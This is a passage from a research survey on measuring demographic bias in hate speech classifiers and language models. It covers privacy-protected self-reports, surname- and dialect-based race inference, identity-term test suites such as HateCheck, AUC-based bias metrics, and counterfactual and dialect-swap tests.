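The researcher learns that about 20% of the respondents belong to group A but can't be sure whether any particular respondent does. Of every 35 people who say yes, about 15 belong to group A.

Those 20 wrong labels are also why noise hurts small groups most. In the example of 1,000 posts, the noisy data would put about 350 authors in group A, 200 of whom belong to group B. The label for group B would be far more reliable, with only 50 wrong entries out of 650. This mixing shrinks the apparent gap from 10 points to 3.5. An auditor who knows the probabilities can correct for this on average, but the correction also magnifies chance errors. The 95% margin of error on the gap grows from about 6 points with accurate labels to at least 12, more than the gap itself. If group A had written only 20 of the 1,000 posts, about 94% of the authors labeled as group A would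 belong to group B.

LinkedIn adds much less noise. Its software keeps a member's answer with a probability of about 95% and otherwise replaces it with one of five other categories at random. The company has the true answers and adds the noise before each analysis, whereas the spinner hides the truth even from the person running the survey. The usual measure of such protection is differential privacy, which limits how much more likely a recorded answer can be under one true answer than under another:

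Pr(recorded answer | true answer 1) ≤ e^ε × Pr(recorded answer | true answer 2)

A smaller ε means more privacy. With the spinner, the largest possible ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. LinkedIn's ε is 4.5, which allows a ratio of about 90. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that this is high for a safeguard on its own and rely mainly on encryption, deletion and internal rules. Even at this ε, about half of the records labeled as belonging to a group that makes up 1% of respondents would belong to other people. Meta had a similar problem with a system for reducing racial disparities in who sees its advertisements. Bogen reports that Meta had to merge Native American, Asian, Pacific Islander and multiracial people into one category to keep the system's privacy guarantee, which makes it impossible to see how the system treats any of these groups separately.

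### What LinkedIn's audits found

*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) first described LinkedIn's system, but its demonstrations left out the encrypted calculation. By June 2026 the full version was in regular use, and Osoba and colleagues reported results for two ranking systems.

One of these systems ranks members, and the researchers checked whether it placed Black, Hispanic and Native American members lower than their relevance justified, compared with members near them in the list. They found no statistically significant sign of this in the top six positions. The other system recommends items to members, and the researchers compared the quality of its recommendations across six racial and ethnic groups. The confidence intervals for all six overlapped, which LinkedIn counts as low bias.

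These results are only partly reassuring. Two confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant, so checking for overlap can miss such differences. The intervals also don't account for errors in the inferred probabilities. Every group in the second audit scored below 80% of the average for all the system's users, probably because the audit had to leave out people outside the United States and in certain states. Neither system moderates content, so the results don't cover wrongly flagged posts.

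The method is also expensive. Osoba and colleagues estimate that testing software that runs across two parties cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable single-party program. A large platform could afford that, but a university group with a few thousand donated posts would probably do better with a trusted third party and ordinary encryption.

### What self-reports have shown about annotators

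Researchers have had far more success asking annotators. For the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, 8,472 crowd workers labelled 39,565 posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube, producing 135,556 labels. They also answered questions about their age, gender, race, religion, education, income, sexual orientation and politics. About 93% stated their income, and about the same share stated their sexual orientation. The contrast with LinkedIn's 6% suggests that people will answer sensitive questions as part of a paid task, though crowd workers may also worry about losing the payment if they refuse.

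With these answers, *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* compares how annotators with and without a given attribute labelled the same posts. Its measure of bias covers the posts on which the two groups disagreed, and runs from −1, if people with the attribute always gave the milder label, to +1, if they always gave the harsher one. Differences between the groups were widespread. Language models told to answer as people with the same attributes showed different biases, so they were a poor substitute for real annotators. Even this corpus was too small to give statistically significant results for some minorities.

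*When Does Demographic Information Help?*, from May 2026, tests whether an annotator's attributes help a model predict the annotator's label. The researchers randomly split a larger version of the corpus into training and test data 1,400 times and trained models with and without the attributes. The attributes helped most when annotators had largely agreed on the training posts but disagreed on the test posts. More training data also helped, as did labels that allowed for "unclear" and test annotators whose combination of attributes had appeared in training.

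The improvement was usually small. The researchers measured how often a model scored a post labelled hateful above one labelled harmless, where chance is 50%. Under favourable conditions, adding the annotators' attributes raised this from 64.7% to 66.0%. On an easier split of the data, the same kind of model reached about 92.3% with or without them. Randomly shuffling the attributes among annotators made predictions slightly worse, which suggests that the 1.3-point improvement came from real differences between people. The favourable conditions are only correlated with the improvement, and the researchers do not claim that each one causes it.

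Neither study can show whether a classifier is fair to authors, because the corpus has no demographic data about them. Even a model that predicted every annotator's label perfectly might wrongly flag one group's posts more often than another's. To find out, researchers would have to give the people who wrote the 39,565 posts the same questionnaire the annotators answered.

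## The case for inferring attributes from names, photos, places and dialect

Most people whose writing is in a text dataset will never see a questionnaire about their demographics. An auditor can still infer their group labels from a proxy, such as a name, a photo, a place or a dialect. Inference uses existing data and doesn't require anyone's cooperation. It also covers everyone for whom the proxy is available, so people who distrust the platform can't distort the audit by refusing to answer.

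Inferring attributes helps outside auditors the most. Researchers who audited how Meta delivers job and housing advertisements took people's race from public voter records, and their findings were a starting point for a lawsuit by the US Department of Justice. Only a few states' voter records include race, so Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, propose inferring it to make audits possible in other states. Huang and colleagues argue that rough labels can still be informative, because a large gap between inferred groups shows that a classifier treats some sets of users differently, even if those sets don't exactly match the attributes they are named after.

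### Names and places

The usual method of inferring race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on the racial make-up of each common surname with census counts of each racial group in every area.

The auditor wants P(r | s, g), the probability that a person with surname *s* who lives in area *g* belongs to group *r*. The rules of probability give

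P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r, s)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The surname table supplies P(r | s). No such table supplies P(g | r, s), the share of group-*r* people with that surname who live in the area. BISG replaces it with P(g | r), the share of all group-*r* people who live there. This is valid if, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. Dividing by the sum over all groups makes the probabilities add up to 1:

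P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ over r′ of [ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′) ]

Suppose that half the people with a certain surname belong to group A and half to group B. Suppose also that 0.4% of group A lives in a certain area but only 0.1% of group B, so a member of group A is four times as likely to live there. For a resident with that surname,

- group A: 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.0020
- group B: 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005
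- probability of group A: 0.0020 / 0.0025 = 80%

Group A does not have to be a majority in the area. If group A makes up 10% of the country's population and group B the rest, only about 31% of the area's residents belong to group A.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes an extended version that also multiplies by the share of each group with the person's first name. If the first name in the example is twice as common in group B as in group A, the odds that the person belongs to group A fall from 4:1 to 2:1, which is a probability of 67%.

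More precise locations and larger name lists make these inferences more accurate. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) reports that a person's ZIP code provides most of the benefit of knowing their location, though census blocks, which are much smaller, work best. Rosenman, Olivella and Imai (2023), in *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, compiled larger name lists from the voter files of six southern states, where most voters state their race when they register. With these lists, BISG put 13.2% of voters in the wrong group, down from 16.7%, and missed 41% of Asian American voters, down from half.

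The output is a probability, and auditors usually use it directly instead of assigning each person to one group. If 100 people each have an 80% probability of belonging to group A, about 20 of them should belong to other groups, but assigning everyone to their most likely group would put all 100 in group A. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates* notes that BISG was not designed to assign race to individuals. Its analysis adds up the probabilities and leaves out Native American and multiracial workers because the estimates for them are less reliable.

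The weighted average that Osoba and colleagues use at LinkedIn can also give each group's false positive rate. Suppose three harmless posts have authors whose probabilities of belonging to group A are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and the classifier flags only the first post. That flag counts as 0.8 of a mistake against group A and 0.2 of a mistake against group B:

- FPR(A) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 57%
- FPR(B) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.9) = 12.5%

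With thousands of posts, these weighted averages become stable enough to compare, although errors in the probabilities can still distort the gap.

BISG has spread to many fields where records lack race. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) applies it to voters in Los Angeles, because California doesn't ask for race at registration. A credit bureau applied it to borrowers' files for *Trends in medical debt in the United States by imputed borrower race*, which cites concordance statistics of 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest groups. A concordance of 0.95 for Hispanic borrowers means that if one Hispanic and one non-Hispanic borrower are picked at random, the method gives the Hispanic borrower the higher probability of being Hispanic 95% of the time.

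That is an easier test than identifying the right group. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared the results of the version with first names with the self-reported race of more than 38 million voters. The method identified the right group for about 91% of white voters and 77% of Black voters. It was correct for about 86% of Hispanic men and 79% of Hispanic women, and for about 65% of Asian men and 55% of Asian women. Part of the difference between men and women comes from women who take the surname of a husband of another race.

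Names and places are harder to get for social media posts because published datasets usually omit them. Even so, the review *Methods to Establish Race or Ethnicity of Twitter Users* found 14 studies that used census data on surnames, geography or both.

### Photos and self-descriptions

A profile photo is another possible proxy. Face-analysis software compares the face in the photo with patterns learned from labelled photos and estimates the person's age, gender and race. Huang and colleagues used this method to label people who wrote hate speech tweets. Airbnb instead has people judge what race a user appears to be, based on the user's name and photo.

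Photos have one advantage over dialect for auditing text classifiers because they are separate from the text. If an auditor groups authors by the words they use, the same words may determine both an author's group and whether the classifier flags the text.

Some users describe themselves in public, which comes closer to a self-report. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)Fair Mistakes on Social Media*, used Reddit "flair", a short tag that users can display beside their name in a particular forum. They collected tags from forums where people customarily show their gender, year of birth or native language, then downloaded those users' comments from across the site. This gave them 2,991 users who described themselves as women, 2,842 as men and 1,149 as trans. They dropped anyone whose tags pointed to more than one label, and they did not infer a user's generation from the forum alone, since anyone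 can comment in a forum for baby boomers.

The labels are probably accurate, but they exist only for people who chose to display them. For native language, only 411 users had both a usable tag and enough long comments.

Researchers can also use self-descriptions to train a model that labels other people. Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022), in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, trained the language model BERT on tweets by people who had stated their gender, then applied it to hate speech datasets with no gender labels. When they kept only its more confident predictions, about 79% were right.

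### Asking a language model

Large language models have made inference from names much easier. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), Dasanaike gave six models a person's name and location with a list of categories, and asked for one category in return. The models received no examples. The test used 10,000 voters from Florida and 10,000 from North Carolina, divided equally among four groups. For Florida, the best model and BISG identified the following shares of each group correctly:

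| Group | BISG (surname and county) | Gemini 3 Flash (full name and county) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| Black | 48.8% | 81.7% |
| Hispanic | 88.8% | 92.3% |
| Asian | 48.5% | 72.8% |
| All four | 68.2% | 83.8% |

The improvement for Black voters matters most for audits of hate speech classifiers. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so BISG often can't distinguish the two groups. First and middle names carry more information about race.

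The comparison favours the language model partly because the groups were equal in size. BISG does best on white voters, who would make up more of a typical sample. The language model also had first names, which BISG did not. When the models received only a surname and county, Gemini's accuracy in Florida fell to 76.0%, and four of the other five models did worse than BISG. North Carolina's voter file is freely available online, so the models may have been trained on it, but Florida's is harder to obtain and the results there were similar.

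On a separate sample of 1,000 local officials, about 65% of them white, Gemini was right 90.4% of the time. A method combining photos with names had reached 88.8% accuracy on the same data. If that result holds more widely, auditors may have little reason to collect photos when they have full names.

Language models can also infer people's groups from their names where no census surname table exists, but only if names differ between groups. In Lebanon, where voter records include religious sect, Gemini identified 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters but 12.2% of Roman Catholics. Auditors who don't want to send names to an outside company can train a small model on a large model's answers and run it on their own computers. Dasanaike found that such models also beat BISG.

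### A model of African American English

A hate speech dataset that contains only text still shows how people write, even without names, photos or places. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built a model that estimates how much of a tweet is in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Use of the dialect is closely linked to being African American, though many African Americans don't use it and some of its speakers are not African American.

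Nobody had labelled enough tweets by dialect to train such a model, so the researchers used location instead:

1. They took tweets from 2013 with coordinates in the United States and removed advertising, retweets and posts by accounts with 1,000 or more followers. That left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users.
2. They matched each tweet to its census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, and looked up the shares of residents who were Black, white, Hispanic and Asian.
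3. They averaged these shares over each user's tweets, which gave a rough guess at the user's surroundings and perhaps the user's race.
4. They had the model learn four word lists, one for each group, by repeatedly reassigning every word in every tweet to one of the lists.

The reassignment is where location and language come together. The probability of assigning a word to list *k* is proportional to

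[ (N_wk + β/V) / (N_k + β) ] × [ (N_mk + α × π_uk) / (N_m + α) ]

The left bracket is roughly this word's share of list *k*. *N_wk* is the number of times the model has put the word on the list, *N_k* is the number of words on the list, *V* is the vocabulary size, and β is a small correction for rare words. The right bracket measures how well the list fits the rest of the tweet and the author's surroundings. *N_m* is the number of other words in the tweet, *N_mk* is how many of them are on list *k*, and *π_uk* is the group's share of the population where the author tweets.

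The researchers set α to 10, so an author's surroundings count as much as ten extra words in the tweet. For a nine-word tweet by someone whose surroundings are 30% Black, if six of the other eight words are on the list for Black areas, the right bracket is (6 + 3) / (8 + 10), or 0.5. If none are, it is 3 / 18, or 0.17. The wording can outweigh the location, so someone in a mostly Black area can get a low score for a tweet written in standard English.

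The researchers could not check the results against users' actual dialects, so they looked for features that linguists had already documented. Of 31 spellings associated with African American English, 30 were at least as common on the list for Black areas as on the others, and 13 were at least 100 times as common. Tweets by people who mostly used words from that list were about 12 times as likely to contain the "habitual be", as in "I be tripping". The model did worse on other groups. Its "Asian" list contained many words from foreign languages, including Spanish.

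Using the model, the researchers soon found problems that nobody could have measured without some kind of label. A popular language-identification program labeled 13.2% of tweets by the strongly Black-aligned users as non-English, compared with 7.6% for white-aligned users. The researchers read 300 tweets that this program or Twitter's own had labeled non-English, and only three were clearly in another language. A company that discarded "non-English" posts before surveying opinion would therefore have lost a larger share of the posts in African American English.

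The researchers also used their model to correct the program's errors, without needing anyone to state their race. They overruled the program when the model was confident that a tweet was in American English. On new tweets, the share of strongly Black-aligned messages recognised as English rose from 80.1% to 99.5%, and the white-aligned share rose from 96.8% to 99.9%.

### What dialect inference found in hate speech data

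In 2019, two groups of researchers used this model to audit hate speech classifiers. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a simple word-counting classifier on each of five Twitter datasets: the Davidson corpus and collections by Waseem and Hovy, Waseem alone, Golbeck and colleagues, and Founta and colleagues. They then ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by users whose language was on average at least 80% Black-aligned, and 14.5 million by users whose language was on average at least 80% white-aligned.

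| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson corpus | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Davidson corpus | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck and colleagues | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Founta and colleagues | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

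The only label applied more often to white-aligned tweets was "racism", by the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data. That classifier flagged well under 1% of tweets in either group as racist.

These are flag rates, not false positive rates, because nobody had labelled the millions of tweets for abuse. The Black-aligned tweets might have contained more abuse, or more of the words that annotators tend to mark as abusive. To test this, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same word. Among tweets with a spelling of the n-word that African Americans often use innocuously, most differences shrank and some reversed. For example, the classifier trained on the Davidson corpus called 57.8% of these Black-aligned tweets hate speech and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. But among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on Founta and colleagues' data called Black-aligned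 tweets hate speech 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones.

The low rate of abuse on Twitter is another reason to think that many of the flags were mistakes. Founta and colleagues estimated that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. A classifier that labels 18% of one group's tweets and 8% of another's as abusive is probably wrong about most of the tweets it flags in both groups.

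In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) could measure errors directly because they tested on tweets that annotators had labelled. They trained one small neural network on the Davidson corpus and another on Founta and colleagues' data, and used Blodgett and colleagues' model to infer the dialect of the test tweets.

| Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
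|---|---|---|
| Davidson corpus: wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson corpus: wrongly called harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta and colleagues: wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta and colleagues: wrongly called harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers were too harsh on tweets in African American English and too lenient on those in the other dialect. Overall accuracy on the Davidson corpus did not reveal this. It was higher for African American English (94.3% compared with 87.5%), presumably because annotators had labeled nearly all of those tweets offensive and the classifier did the same.

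The 46.3% is the share of tweets the classifier flagged among all those that annotators had not labelled "offensive", including tweets labelled "hate speech". It is often misread as the share of harmless tweets flagged. By Maronikolakis and colleagues' count, annotators labelled about 3% of the corpus's tweets in African American English as harmless and 4% as hate speech. More than half of the tweets used to calculate the 46.3% may therefore not have been harmless. The direction of the bias is well supported, but the fivefold difference is not a reliable measure of its size.

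Sap and colleagues also had 5.4 million tweets by survey participants who had stated their race, including 374 African Americans. The classifier trained on the Davidson corpus gave these tweets an average probability of being "offensive" of 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. When the researchers grouped a different set of tweets by inferred dialect, the averages were 38.7% and 18.5%. The gap was therefore also present with self-reported race, but it was much smaller.

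Error rates can also miss bias in the labels. If annotators mislabel a friendly tweet as offensive, a classifier that flags it is counted as correct. Sap and colleagues therefore had crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets, telling some of them a tweet's likely dialect or asking them to consider its author's likely race. In both cases, the average rating of how offensive a tweet in African American English could be to anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment can't show which ratings were correct.

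### From 2019 to current systems

Both studies tested classifiers that are now obsolete. Follow-up work first looked more closely at the datasets. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) inferred the dialect of tweets in Founta and colleagues' dataset and found that certain topics were both strongly associated with African American English and disproportionately labelled abusive.

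Maronikolakis and colleagues then tested BERT, a much stronger model than those of 2019. Trained on part of the Davidson corpus, it classified 94.1% of tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 40.5% of those in standard English. Annotators had labeled 93.2% and 40.7% as offensive, so BERT had mostly learned to reproduce their labels. Training on equal numbers of tweets in each dialect made no real difference.

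The pattern reverses in HateXplain, where annotators labelled 15.3% of posts in African American English as hateful, compared with 35.0% of posts in standard English. This may be because many of the posts come from Gab, a site known for hosting far-right groups. An auditor therefore can't assume that a gap found in one dataset exists in another.

The closest evidence on moderation systems built on current language models comes from Chance and Chang, who found failures on reclaimed slurs. They did not infer anyone's dialect, so their tests don't show whether the gaps measured in 2019 have narrowed.

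### Using names to test chatbots

Auditors can also use names without inferring anything about real people. They send a chatbot the same request several times, changing only the user's name, and compare the answers. Any consistent difference must come from the name. This matters because a chatbot may store a user's name from one conversation, and the name may affect its answers long afterwards.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes a large test in which OpenAI researchers compared ChatGPT's answers to users whose names are associated with different genders and races. To study real conversations without having people read them, the researchers had another language model compare the answers and look for harmful stereotypes. They found no difference in overall quality between groups. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1% of cases overall,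 and in up to about 1% for some types of task with older models. They were most common in open-ended requests, such as writing a story.

These low rates depend on a language model's judgments. The model agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time about gender stereotypes, but less often about racial ones, so the results for race are less certain. The test also changes only the name in each request, so it can't detect whether a chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in African American English.

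## The case for testing the text instead of grouping its authors

If a classifier rates "I am a gay man" as abusive, it is wrong no matter who wrote the sentence. An auditor can find this mistake without asking authors about themselves or guessing their race from a name or dialect. The test uses no personal data, so none can leak, and anyone with access to the classifier can repeat the test on each new version.

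Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, took this approach because developers of text classifiers usually know nothing about authors or readers. They say a classifier has "unintended bias" if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. Whether that bias is unfair depends on how a website uses the scores. If a classifier scores comments containing the word "gay" too high, a site that deletes high-scoring comments makes it hard to discuss gay life. If moderators instead check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, the same comments would appear sooner than others.

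### Grouping texts by the identities they mention

The auditor sorts texts by the people they mention, who may not be their authors, and compares the classifier's errors across these groups. Dixon and colleagues tried this on a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and the classifier had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

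To measure this, the researchers put 50 identity terms into templates such as "I hate all [identity]" and "[identity] people are just like everyone else". This produced about 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, and the template determined each sentence's label. They then compared false positive rates across the terms, using the same sum that Huang and colleagues later used for groups of authors.

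False positive rates depend on the cutoff, and many sites choose their own cutoff or use the scores only to decide what moderators read first. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a classifier ranks texts, whatever the cutoff:

AUC = Pr(a random harmless text scores lower than a random toxic text)

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) calculate three versions of this score for each group. They call texts that don't mention the group "background" and toxic texts "positive".

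| Measure | Harmless texts | Toxic texts | Likely problem if the value is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | The classifier can't tell toxic from harmless in texts about the group |
| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | Mention the group | Background | It wrongly flags harmless texts about the group |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | Background | Mention the group | It misses toxic texts about the group |

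Suppose four comments mention gay people. The two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.7, and the two toxic ones 0.8 and 0.95. Among four background comments, the harmless ones score 0.1 and 0.2 and the toxic ones 0.6 and 0.9. Each measure compares four pairs:

- Subgroup AUC: all four pairs are in the right order, so the value is 1.
- BPSN AUC: three of four are, because the harmless comment at 0.7 outranks the toxic one at 0.6, so the value is 0.75.
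- BNSP AUC: all four are, so the value is 1.

The ranking is perfect within each set of comments, but any cutoff low enough to catch the toxic comment at 0.6 also catches the harmless one at 0.7.

A classifier can also overrate a group's harmless texts without putting any of them above a toxic one. To detect that, Borkan and colleagues compare harmless texts with each other:

Negative average equality gap = 0.5 − Pr(a harmless background text scores higher than a harmless text about the group)

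A value of 0 means no shift. In the example, the value is 0.5, the maximum, because both harmless comments about gay people score higher than both of the others.

The researchers used the template sentences to apply these measures to the first and sixth versions of Perspective API's toxicity classifier. For "homosexual", the first version had a BPSN AUC of 0.43, which is worse than chance. By the sixth version, the developers had added harmless texts containing such terms to the training data, and the BPSN AUC had risen to 0.91. For "gay", it rose from 0.57 to 0.84, but the average equality gap barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.47. Harmless sentences containing "gay" outscored toxic sentences less often than before, but they still scored higher than other harmless sentences.

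These measures replaced one called pinned AUC, which is calculated on a mix of a group's texts and a sample of all texts. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues deleted half of the harmless test sentences containing "gay". Pinned AUC for that term rose from 0.87 to 0.91 for the first version of the classifier, which made it look less biased although only the test had changed. Real data are nearly always unbalanced in this way.

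Borkan and colleagues also built a dataset of 1.8 million real comments labelled for toxicity, now known as Civil Comments. For 450,000 of them, crowd workers recorded which identities the comment mentioned. These labels cover phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a list of terms would miss. About 8% of all comments were labelled toxic, compared with 28% of those mentioning gay people.

Both versions of the classifier did worse on these comments than on the templates, and their performance varied more from group to group. The sixth version did better than the first on short comments, but there was little improvement when the researchers included longer ones. The template results had made the improvement look more general than it was.

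### Auditing a closed model with few queries

Running hundreds of thousands of comments through a company's classifier costs money, and the company may limit how many an outsider can submit. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, propose a method that chooses which texts to submit. It estimates the difference between two groups' subgroup AUCs:

1. The auditor submits a small, varied batch of texts and records the scores.
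2. The auditor trains two small language models to imitate the closed one. Both must stay close to every recorded score, but one makes the difference between the groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. The true difference should lie between the two.
3. The auditor submits the texts on which the two imitations disagree most, because those scores rule out the most possibilities.
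4. The auditor repeats steps 2 and 3 until the range is narrow enough, and reports its midpoint.

For their hate speech experiment, the researchers built a badly biased classifier by flipping training labels on texts about marginalised groups, which created an AUC difference of about 0.14. They then audited it 20 times with about 50,000 texts from Civil Comments. The method needed 144 queries on average to bring the error below 0.02, while random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. To bring the error below 0.05, the method needed 80 queries and random sampling needed 452.

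The 41-fold reduction in queries was for a large bias that the researchers had introduced themselves. When they audited GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, for gender differences in guessing people's occupations from biographies, the method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. The range was also less reliable in that audit, because the small models imitated the commercial one less well. The method also requires every text available for the audit to have a true label and a group label already, so it helps an outsider who has Civil Comments but not one who has unlabelled posts.

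### Test suites

Overall accuracy on a set of collected posts does not show which kinds of post a classifier gets wrong. *HateCheck* addresses this with a method from software engineering, where testers check each function of a program separately. It draws on earlier research and interviews with 21 people from 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. From an initial list of 59 functions, it keeps the 29 that could be tested with cases that have clear answers. Eighteen cover kinds of hate, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 cover harmless texts that resemble hate, such as a post that quotes an insult in order to condemn it.

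Of the 3,901 cases, 3,495 came from 460 templates. The researchers filled most of these templates with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators labelled each case. The researchers dropped 22 cases on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with all other cases from the same templates. This left 3,728 cases.

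In December 2020 and January 2021, they tested Perspective, a commercial rival called SiftNinja, and two versions of BERT, one trained on the Davidson corpus and the other on Founta and colleagues' data. The table gives the share of cases each classifier got right.

| Cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
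| All harmless cases | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| Neutral statements naming a group | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Negated hate ("No [identity] deserves to die") | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Condemnations that quote hate | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |

SiftNinja did well on harmless cases because it hardly flagged anything. Perspective, which performed best overall, flagged most of the cases in which someone objected to hate. The suite also allows comparisons between target groups, because it uses the same templates for all seven. The BERT model trained on the Davidson corpus classified 35% of the cases about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other six groups.

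Later language models still fail some of these tests. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) gives error rates for three models, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. Llama-3 was wrong on 8% of neutral statements naming a group, but on 71% of reclaimed slurs and 94% of condemnations that quote hate. Mistral and Flan-T5 were wrong on 77% and 85% of those condemnations. Llama-3 therefore rarely mistook an identity term alone for hate speech, but it usually failed to distinguish hateful uses of a phrase from reclaimed or quoted ones.

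*SEAHateCheck* (2026) applies the same design to Southeast Asian languages. In one set of its results, OpenAI's o3 got 24% to 94% of cases right, depending on the test, and DeepSeek got 7% to 100%. All these models are older than the strongest current ones, so the exact rates may be out of date.

A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one. The HateCheck paper warns that passing a test shows only that the classifier lacks one particular weakness, and it recommends using the suite alongside real posts.

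### Changing only the identity term

A counterfactual test compares two versions of one text. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the example of a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely. If *f(x)* is the score of the original and *f(x′)* the score after the swap, they require

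|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text and every permitted swap, where ε is a small tolerance. Averaging the left side over many texts gives a single measure of how much identity terms matter to the classifier.

Deciding which swaps to permit is difficult. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so equal scores would be a mistake. Garg and colleagues mostly avoid such pairs by concentrating on harmless comments, where a swap is less likely to change the right answer. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, keep a swap only if the language model GPT-2 assigns the new sentence at least as high a probability as the original. A hateful sentence linking Muslims to terrorism becomes less probable with "Jew" in it, so they don't require equal scores for that pair.

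Training on the remaining pairs cut the average score difference from 0.43 to 0.04 on simple template sentences and from 0.50 to 0.04 on stereotypes. The researchers had expected a sensible classifier to keep distinguishing between groups on stereotypes. Their explanation for the second drop is that stereotypes are not always hateful, but the classifier may also have learned to ignore the terms even where they matter.

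Passing a swap test doesn't guarantee equal error rates either, even for the groups mentioned. Comments about different groups differ in more than the identity term, and the other words can also cause errors. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, measured both swap effects and error rates on Civil Comments. When they added copies of the training comments with the identity terms swapped, the average effect of a racial swap on BERT's predictions fell from 3.2 percentage points to 0.5. But the gap in false positive rates between comments mentioning Black people and those mentioning white people grew from 0.5 points to 5.9.

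### Changing only the dialect

The same idea works for the way a text is written. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people hear recordings in different dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers instead put texts in African American English or Standard American English into a prompt about the person who says them, and compared the probabilities the language model assigned to different traits. The prompt never mentioned race, and in one version of the test the two texts had the same meaning.

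The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports that language models judged speakers of African American English more negatively and matched them with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder case, the models chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect. The prejudice was no weaker in larger models. Training with human feedback made models describe African Americans more favourably when race was explicit, but the prejudice against the dialect remained, so the gap between judgements based on stated race and those based on dialect grew.

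Newer models behave similarly. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English and crowd workers' rewrites of them in Standard American English. LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rated each version from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American English versions less favourably, and the difference grew when they rated both versions together, as a model that ranks job applicants or posts might. It grew further when the prompt named the dialects, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues had found for explicit mentions of race.

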